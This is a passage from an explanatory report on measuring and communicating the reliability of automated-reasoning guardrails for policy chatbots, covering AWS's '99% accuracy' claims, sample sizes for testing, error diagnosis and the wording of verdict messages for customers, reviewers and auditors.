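A reversed answer is an unusually clear mistake. Real chatbots also confuse similar benefits, apply last year's limit or overlook an exception on another page. An and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave testing on naturally occurring errors to future work. The published table doesn't show which kinds of altered answer produced the ten wrong approvals. If most were answers with missing conditions, the false-positive rate for those answers would be much higher than 1.8%, because the test included only 56 of them.

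Mechanical labels can be wrong too. If the question already mentions a condition, removing it from the answer doesn't make the answer wrong, and a guardrail that approves the answer is unfairly marked as making an error. The labels on the correct answers can be too lenient, because people judged those answers as ordinary readers and a solver's standard is stricter. When Wang and colleagues relabeled contract passages by the solver's standard, about a third of the "entailment" labels changed. Some of ARc's 962 refusals of correct answers may therefore be defensible, and its recall may be higher than 14.9% by the solver's standard, although a user who asked a simple question and got no answer is unlikely to care about the difference.

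The paper lists other limits. Documents with numerical tables, cross-references or unstated assumptions are hard to formalize without human review, and subtle points such as ambiguous pronouns also cause difficulty.

### Several chances to pass

The 99.4% applies to a single check of each answer. If the application sends rejected answers back for rewriting, a wrong answer can be checked several times. At a false-positive rate of 1.8% per check, about 7% of wrong answers would pass within four attempts if the checks were independent. The real figure could be lower, because rewriting often corrects the answer, or higher, because the chatbot adjusts its wording to satisfy the check.

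An and colleagues report something close to a test of this. After up to ten rounds of rewriting on ConditionalQA-logic, ARc approved 123 answers. Taking the verdicts of a panel of three model judges as the truth, they found a soundness rate of 89.9% for ARc, which implies that the panel rejected roughly 53 of the 123. The other methods' rewritten answers generally did worse under outside judges, and the paper presents the comparison as favorable to ARc. Model judges often make mistakes, so the panel may have been wrong about many of the 53. Still, nobody has shown that the 99% figure holds for rewritten answers, which are most of what an application with a rewriting loop serves.

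### Items that drop out of the count

Leaving items out of the denominator also changes a percentage. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) reports that 96% of the checks accepted by one component of its system were right. Of the 30 checks the component accepted, an SMT solver confirmed 22, refuted one and could not decide seven, because the formal rules lacked facts such as which types of server belong to a certain family. The 96% is 22 of the 23 decided checks. The share for all 30 could be anywhere from 73% to 97%, depending on how many of the undecided checks were right. The paper discloses the exclusion, but a reader who sees only the percentage wouldn't know about it.

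A rate can also be perfect because the test covers only what the guardrail was built to stop. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* discusses an earlier guardrail for medical-record agents, by Hong and colleagues, under which 0% of runs were unsafe. That guardrail enforces 23 rules, and "unsafe" meant breaking one of them, so the rate had to be 0%. The paper's own, broader rules blocked 55.7% of the guarded runs, though many of those blocks may be excessive. Readers need the list of rules behind each figure to interpret it.

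### Amazon's "up to 99%"

Most customers will have seen the 99% figure in Amazon's announcements, but its wording keeps changing. In December 2024, AWS gave no percentage and wrote that automated reasoning tools are "not guessing or predicting accuracy". When the service became generally available in August 2025, AWS promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The launch post, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), shortened this to "verification accuracy". AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) used the longer wording again in November.

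In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (All Things Distributed, February 2026), Cook, an Amazon vice president and one of An's co-authors, said that the service "can verify accuracy by up to 99%". He also listed "getting autoformalization right" among the biggest challenges, and the 99% figure depends on that step. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (June 2026) repeated the claim alongside a promise of "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing".

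The launch post and the announcements of August 2025 and June 2026 do not identify the dataset, metric or method behind the figure. Taken literally, a rate for "detecting correct responses" is recall, which was between 15% and 28% in An and colleagues' test. Accuracy in the usual sense was between 42% and 50%. Of the five rates, only soundness reached 99%. The first version of their paper, dated November 12, 2025, three months after the public figure appeared, also claims more than 99% soundness. AWS has not said which rate it was quoting, but it was probably soundness, from this test or a similar one.

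If that guess is right, the announcements use "accuracy" for a measure that a program can maximize by approving nothing. "Up to" weakens the claim further, since one good result on one dataset would make it true. The unreviewed Ryanair policy's score of 96.8% therefore doesn't contradict the claim.

Newer claims no longer include a number. According to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, AWS's chief executive introduced Greenlight, a service for agents, in December 2026 with the words "no chance of misinterpretation". Greenlight turns rules written in ordinary language into formulas, so somebody can measure how often it misinterprets them, but the article gives no such measurement.

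### Independent evidence

No independent test of ARc with published error counts appears to exist. An outside group can't repeat An and colleagues' test exactly, because the altered version of ConditionalQA it used is not public. Nearly all the paper's authors work for AWS.

The closest thing to an outside trial is *The cure?* (2025) by tecRacer, a consulting firm that works with AWS. The firm invented an insurer that covers damage by zombies, vampires and aliens, let the service extract the rules, and asked it a few questions. The service labeled an answer about a customer with 51 zombies "valid" in one run and "ambiguous translation" in another. tecRacer concludes that the service doesn't always give the same result for the same input. However, the text reads "plans to hold" in the printed log of the first run and "plans to held" in that of the second, so a typing error may have caused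 the change. Either explanation matters to a company whose customers make typing errors, but a few questions can't establish an error rate.

Published reviews can make a figure look better supported than it is. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, repeats the claim that ARc exceeds 99% soundness but did not test it himself. He objects that people must handle the cases automatic checking leaves open, and he expects developers who are used to accepting every suggestion to do this badly. The objection is serious because ARc left about nine in ten answers unapproved.

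### Testing a guardrail on the company's own policy

A company that wants to know how well a check works on its leave policy has to test it on a random sample of real questions about that policy and its own chatbot's answers to them. Invented questions about limits and exceptions are also useful, but they belong in a second set with separate results. Mixing the two sets would make the share of hard cases arbitrary, and therefore the measured precision too. Neither set should contain examples used to repair the rules.

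Two people who know the policy label each answer independently, before they see the guardrail's verdict. Four labels are enough: the answer follows from the policy, contradicts the policy, depends on something the answer itself leaves out, or concerns a point the policy doesn't settle. The policy's owner resolves any disagreements, and the company records how many there were. If the two labelers disagreed about one answer in ten, a difference between 98% and 99% reliability means very little.

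The sample has to be larger than most people expect. The table gives the number of approved answers that experts must label to be reasonably sure (with the usual 95% interval) that the share of wrong approvals is below a given limit:

| Limit | No wrong approvals found | One found | Two found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72 | 110 | 140 |
| 3% | 120 | 185 | 240 |
| 1% | 370 | 560 | 720 |

These figures count approvals, and a cautious guardrail approves few answers. Getting 370 approvals would take about 3,500 answers at ARc's approval rate in the benchmark, or about 1,150 at its rate with the reviewed Ryanair policy.

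The experts can label every approved answer and only a random sample of the refused ones. Suppose the guardrail approves 370 of 3,500 answers, all correctly, and the experts find that 110 of 200 sampled refused answers were correct. That rate of 55% suggests that about 1,720 of the 3,130 refused answers were correct. Recall is then roughly 370 / (370 + 1,720), or 18%.

Questions about the same rule tend to succeed or fail together, so the sample should cover many rules. Checking each answer three times shows how much the verdicts vary, but each answer should count only once in the totals. If the application rewrites rejected answers, the test should rewrite them too and judge the version the user would see.

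### Finding out which step failed

The company can't tell what to repair from the total number of wrong approvals alone. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) divide the correctness of a formalization into grounding, faithfulness to the statement, coverage and inference, and check each separately. For a policy guardrail, it is most useful to separate errors in the extracted rules from errors in translating the answer.

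To tell translation errors from errors in the rules, an assistant who can read the formulas writes the correct premises and claim by hand for every wrong verdict and reruns the solver with the same rules. The translation was at fault if the verdict is now right, and the rules are at fault if it is still wrong.

Suppose a chatbot tells a part-time employee with eighteen months of service that she is eligible, and the guardrail approves the answer. If the translation recorded *full_time* as true, correcting it changes the verdict to "satisfiable", and the company should improve the variable's description. If *full_time* was already false, Rule 1 is probably missing a condition, and every other part-timer who asks will get the same wrong approval. Some cases will have both faults, and others will turn out to have a wrong label or an ambiguous policy, so each of these groups needs its own count.

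Two errors can cancel out and produce a correct verdict, so the assistant should also inspect some of the correct approvals. A few dozen will show whether this happens often.

A model judge should check the same answers so that the company can see what the formulas add. The comparison is fair only if both approve the same number of answers, so if the guardrail approves 370, the judge should rank the answers by its confidence and approve its top 370. If the judge's precision is as good, the argument for the guardrail has to be that people can inspect and correct its rules.

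Test results go out of date. Livshits relays a warning by Sallou and colleagues that providers often update closed models without public documentation, which can make earlier results impossible to reproduce. A guardrail that relies on such models for translation can change suddenly even if its rules stay the same. Repeating a smaller version of the test every few months, and after every policy change, would catch a large drop in reliability.

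### What to ask a vendor for

A vendor that quotes a percentage should be able to supply the following:

- All four counts, with undecided and failed checks included
- The number of different answers and documents in the test, and how often each answer was run
- The share of test answers that were correct, and whether the wrong ones came from a real chatbot
- Who labeled the answers, and how often the labelers disagreed
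- Whether people had reviewed the policy model, which confidence threshold applied, and whether rejected answers could be rewritten
- The number of wrong approvals caused by the rules and the number caused by translation
- The results of a model judge on the same answers

Few vendors will have all of this. A buyer who can get only two figures should ask for precision and recall, measured on answers from the buyer's own chatbot.

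## Reporting a verdict so that people do not read too much into it

A guardrail's verdict can be correct and still mislead the person who reads it. For example, the chatbot told the full-time employee with eighteen months of service, "You have 20 days of paid leave, and your bonus will not be affected." The solver can prove only the claim about leave. If the application puts a green "Verified" mark beside the whole reply, she may believe that someone has confirmed her hours and that her bonus is safe.

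Messages that report a verdict can mislead people in three ways. People take "valid" or "verified" to mean "true", the message doesn't mention the parts of the answer that the software left unchecked, or a language model rewords the verdict and gets it wrong.

### What people take "valid" to mean

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. Nihill gives an example in *AWS's Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations*: sharks are fish, no fish live on land, so sharks do not live on land. The argument is valid, but its second premise is doubtful, because mudskippers are fish that spend much of their time on land. Likewise, "valid" is the correct verdict on the chatbot's answer even if the company's rule is out of date or the employee misstated her hours.

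In everyday use, "valid" is closer to "accepted", as with a valid ticket. "Satisfiable" is even more confusing, because it sounds like "satisfactory" but means that the policy doesn't settle the claim. These are words for programmers, and an application shouldn't show them to customers.

People can also read too much into familiar words and symbols. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1999 finding by Houston and Taylor that a seal covering online shops' business and security practices raised shoppers' expectations of the products.

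Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots about confidence labels. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that came from the cited source. One thought that a confident system had already checked its answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

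### Promises and limits from the same company

AWS introduced its checks with a blog post, *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks*. The table compares phrases from that post and from AWS's user guide with limits that the company itself describes:

| Promotional phrase | Limit in AWS's own text |
|---|---|
| "mathematically validate the accuracy of responses" (post) | "Valid" covers only the parts of the text that the policy's variables capture (guide) |
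| "explains why generative AI responses are correct" (post) | A valid result can rest on assumptions that the answer doesn't state (post) |
| "mathematically verifiable explanations" (guide) | Accuracy depends on how well language models translate the text into logic (guide) |

The post's example is an airline's policy on changing tickets. When an answer is valid, the software lists assumptions that must also hold, such as that the customer has the original ticket or that the ticket type allows changes. An application that shows only "valid" leaves out this list, which is the part the customer most needs. AWS now calls an answer that needs extra assumptions "satisfiable", so "valid" seems to have covered weaker results in the preview.

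Byron Cook of Amazon also told Nihill that a chatbot could book someone's tickets and provide an independently checkable artifact showing "why those decisions were the right decisions to make". Such an artifact can show only that the decisions follow from the formulas.

AWS explains most of the limits in a guide for developers. Someone who asks a chatbot about leave is unlikely to read that guide, so the company that runs the chatbot has to put the relevant limits in the message itself.

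### When a language model rewords the verdict

Many applications pass the solver's verdict to a language model, which writes the reply that the user reads. Huang and Deng model the whole process as

*q* → *φ* → *v* → *a*,

where *q* is the user's question, *φ* the formula that a language model writes for it, *v* the solver's verdict and *a* the final reply. The solver also produces a certificate, a record that lets a separate program confirm the verdict. The certificate covers only the step from *φ* to *v*. It can't cover the last step, because it concerns a formula and not an English sentence.

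The model deals with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the policy guarantees the employee 20 days. A fixed mapping *ρ* turns each verdict into the conclusion it supports. If the solver finds no counterexample, the verdict is "unsat" (unsatisfiable), and *ρ*(unsat) is "the claim holds". If it finds one, the verdict is "sat", and *ρ*(sat) is "the claim fails", meaning it doesn't follow. The mapping is easy to get backwards because "unsat" sounds like bad news.

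If *e*(*a*) is the conclusion stated in the reply, the reply reports the verdict faithfully when

*e*(*a*) = *ρ*(*v*).

This definition of faithfulness applies only to the last step. If a bad translation led to the wrong verdict, a reply that repeats that verdict still counts as faithful, even though it is wrong.

Huang and Deng found that a reworded conclusion can contradict a correct verdict. A company might therefore add a monitor, a program that checks each reply before the user sees it. Suppose the solver found no counterexample to the 20 days. A reply may restate the verdict as well as give a conclusion, so the monitor could make any of three comparisons:

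| What the monitor compares | A wrong reply that it would accept |
|---|---|
| The restated verdict with the real verdict | "There is no counterexample, so the policy does not guarantee you 20 days." |
| The restated verdict with the conclusion | "There is a counterexample, so the policy does not guarantee you 20 days." |
| The conclusion with the real verdict | None |

The reply in the top row restates the verdict correctly, so a monitor that doesn't check the conclusion can't distinguish it from a faithful reply. The reply in the middle row is internally consistent and would be faithful if the solver had found a counterexample, so a monitor can detect the mistake only if it has the real verdict. To catch every wrong conclusion, a monitor therefore has to compare the stated conclusion with the real verdict.

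To make that comparison, the monitor must calculate *ρ*(*v*), the correct conclusion, so it might as well print it. Huang and Deng prove that a program that can detect every wrong conclusion can also supply the right one, and vice versa.

In practice, printing the conclusion is better. The proof assumes that the monitor can read the conclusion from the reply without error, but free text may contain double negatives, hedges or two conclusions. A program that prints a fixed sentence doesn't have to interpret anything. The developer should also keep the language model from adding its own paragraph below that sentence, because the paragraph could contradict it.

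AWS's service has seven types of finding instead of two verdicts, but the same solution works, with one fixed sentence for each type. For "satisfiable", the sentence could be "The policy does not settle this."

### Explaining a proof and checking the explanation

A fixed sentence gives the conclusion but not the reasons for it. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, have a neural network explain certificates in English and then test the explanation:

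1. One network turns the certificate into an explanation and copies names directly from the certificate.
2. A second network reconstructs the certificate from the explanation alone.
3. An ordinary program compares the facts in the two certificates.

If *F*(*C*) is the set of facts in the original certificate and *F*(*C*′) the set in the reconstruction, the program calculates

soundness = |*F*(*C*) ∩ *F*(*C*′)| / |*F*(*C*′)| and coverage = |*F*(*C*) ∩ *F*(*C*′)| / |*F*(*C*)|,

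where ∩ picks out the facts that both sets contain and the bars count them. Soundness falls when the reconstruction contains a fact that the original doesn't, and coverage falls when a fact goes missing. An explanation passes only if its soundness is 100%.

The researchers tested this on 420 certificates about financial compliance procedures, such as a proof that one step of a customer check can lead to another:

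| Method | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|
| Trained networks, best single setting | 61.7% |
| Best of 16 pairs of large language models | 76.1% |
| Trained networks, choosing among 37 settings | 90.0% |
| The same, with sentence patterns not used in training | 82.4% |

The trained networks beat the language models only when the networks could try several settings. For about half of the certificate types, the system tried all 37 settings and kept the explanation with the best coverage, while each pair of language models got one attempt. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that language models could use the same strategy, at a higher cost. Some of the published percentages don't match the counts (30 out of 35 is reported as 87%), so the figures are approximate.

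Of the 42 explanations that failed, 20 put a correctly copied name in the wrong part of the proof, 14 left names out, and 8 misdescribed the structure of the proof.

For a leave policy, the passing standard is too weak. "You are eligible because you have at least twelve months of service" could pass because it contains no false fact, but it omits the requirement to work full time. A part-time colleague might rely on it. A company using this method would also have to require full coverage of the policy's conditions.

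A policy guardrail may not need a trained network to explain its results. The explanations in the training data came from 48 templates, which a program could have filled in directly. The researchers object that somebody has to write new templates for every type of certificate, but a guardrail has only a few types of result, so writing templates for them is a small job. The researchers also did not formally test how well people understand the networks' explanations, although the owners of the procedures found them comprehensible.

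### How labels change people's judgment

No published experiment seems to have tested what customers do when a chatbot's answer about a policy carries a formal verdict. The closest is *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), in which 23 university students wrote mathematical proofs in ordinary language. The software translated each step into Lean, marked it green if Lean verified it, and showed in plain language how it had interpreted the step.

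Students who had doubted their proof didn't immediately become more confident when the software marked all of it as verified. Their confidence rose as they compared each step with what they had meant. One student, who had reported a confidence of 2 out of 5, was surprised by the result and believed it only after making this comparison.

The green marks also drew attention away from mistakes. In three cases, the software proved something other than what the student had written, and the student didn't notice. Students usually looked first at the steps with error messages. The software required them to click "this is what I meant" or "not what I meant" for every step before submitting a proof, but they usually left this until the end.

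Twenty of the 23 participants said that it was useful to know that formal code existed, but that reading it gave them no extra information they needed. The study had no comparison group, and many participants were studying mathematics or computer science. A customer would probably compare less carefully than they did, but wouldn't have to judge a proof. An employee, for example, can easily tell whether "you work full time" is right.

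Tausch and colleagues tested a "formally proven" label with 520 people recruited online in Germany. Participants imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and decided how much of it an adviser should invest. One group had a human adviser, and the others had software with different descriptions:

| Description of the software | Trust (1–5) | Felt understanding (1–5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
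|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified by an inspection body | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Formally proven | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

The differences in trust and investment were small enough to be due to chance. The only clear effect was that people who read that the software was formally proven were more convinced that they knew how it worked. The experiment used imaginary money, and it is only indirect evidence about verdicts on single answers because the label described the software as a whole and no solver checked any advice.

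Carreira and Mendes (2025), in *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, conclude from studies with 15 and 200 participants that users consider formal verification desirable. The studies were about password managers, and they don't show that users know what a proof covers.

The largest recent experiment tested confidence labels and sources rather than formal verdicts. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medication, either correctly or incorrectly. Most screenshots included a confidence indicator, source icons or both. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

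Answers marked as high confidence got an average rating of 3.77, and those marked as low confidence got 3.62. Correct answers got 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. The marking affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were small. After the researchers revealed the truth, average trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence indicator and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. A company that overstates what its checks show may lose more trust when a mistake is discovered.

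Explanations can make people less careful. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares three aids for judging data that an AI tool had extracted: the full source text, retrieved passages, and explanations by a language model. Participants who had the explanations decided quickly but were less likely to detect errors. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could check reduced reliance on wrong ones. These findings are a reason to show the policy sentence itself beside a verdict, not just a fluent explanation.

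A label can also stay in place after the checking behind it has become superficial, as *Verified, not generated* (2026) warns. It studied a university course where people had checked AI-written study materials, and found that students used the label as a substitute for their own checking and trusted it because they knew the person responsible. The paper recommends recording what was checked, by whom and when.

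### Short claims or stated conditions

The main argument for a short message is that people won't read a long one. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said she would probably not check a source if she was in a rush. Readers also learn to skip a warning paragraph if every answer carries the same one. According to *PaperTrail*, simple disclaimers that stay on the screen can work, while some more elaborate cues reduce overreliance but slow people down.

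Stating the conditions matters because the reader is often the only person who can notice that one is false. If the software recorded the employee as full-time because she once mentioned a 30-hour week, a green mark alone gives her no chance to object.

A short message can make the conditions part of the claim by replacing the label with an "if" sentence, such as "If you work full time and have at least twelve months of service, you have 20 days of paid leave." It can leave out facts that don't affect the result. To find them, a program removes one premise at a time and runs the solver again. If the claim still follows without the employee's department, for instance, the message doesn't need to mention the department.

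The report should also be selective about which unchecked parts it mentions. "We did not check your bonus" is useful to a customer because she may act on it, but a general statement that AI can make mistakes doesn't help her decide what to do. Technical details such as the solver's version belong in the auditor's record.

### Messages for three readers

The messages below report the same check of the reply about leave and the bonus. A program can fill them in from the stored results, without a language model. Nobody has tested these wordings, so a company should show them to a few people and ask what they think the software checked.

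For the customer, here the employee who asked:

> You told us that you work full time and have 18 months of service. If that is right, version 3 of the parental leave policy gives you 20 days of paid leave. We did not compare your hours or start date with your personnel record. We also did not check the statement about your bonus. Please ask payroll about that.

The reviewer, who knows the policy but not the notation, needs enough detail to find a mistake:

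In this example report, software checks a chatbot's answer against version 3 of a parental leave policy. The software read the answer as saying that the employee works full time, has 18 complete months of service, and has 20 days of paid leave. The 20 days follow from two rules in the policy model. Employees who work full time and have at least 12 months of service are eligible, and eligible employees have 20 days of paid leave. The software did not check the sentence "Your bonus will not be affected," because the policy model has no variable for bonuses. It also did not check the hours and length of service, which come from the employee's message. The report ends with two questions for the reader to decide: Did the software read the answer correctly? Could anything it left out change the number of days?

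People tend to approve rules too readily and to be confident when they are wrong, so the closing questions have the reviewer look for a particular kind of mistake instead of confirming that everything is fine.

An auditor may need to reconstruct the check months later:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy version | Parental leave, version 3, with the source document, the stored formulas, the name of the person who approved them and the date |
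| How the software read the answer | Premises: *full_time* is true, *months* = 18. Claim: *leave_days* = 20. Three of three translations agreed. The record includes the original question and reply and names the language models |
| What follows | Valid: Rules 1 and 2 and the premises entail the claim. The rules and premises are consistent. The record includes the solver's version and output |
| What the software did not check | The employee's hours and start date; the statement about her bonus; whether the approved rules match the written policy |
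| Message shown | The exact text and the time |

The auditor can rerun the solver on the stored formulas and should get the same verdict. A matching verdict confirms the proof but not the translation, which the auditor has to judge by comparing the formulas with the original question and reply. The auditor can also read the exact text of the message to check that the employee saw the conclusion the verdict supports.

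If the policy doesn't settle a claim, the customer's message has to make that clear without suggesting a probable answer. For the part-time employee, it could read:

> You told us that you work part time and have 18 months of service. Version 3 of the parental leave policy does not settle whether you get paid leave. We have not checked any other agreement that may cover you. Please ask human resources before you make plans.

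Every message names the policy version because a correct verdict can go out of date when the policy changes.
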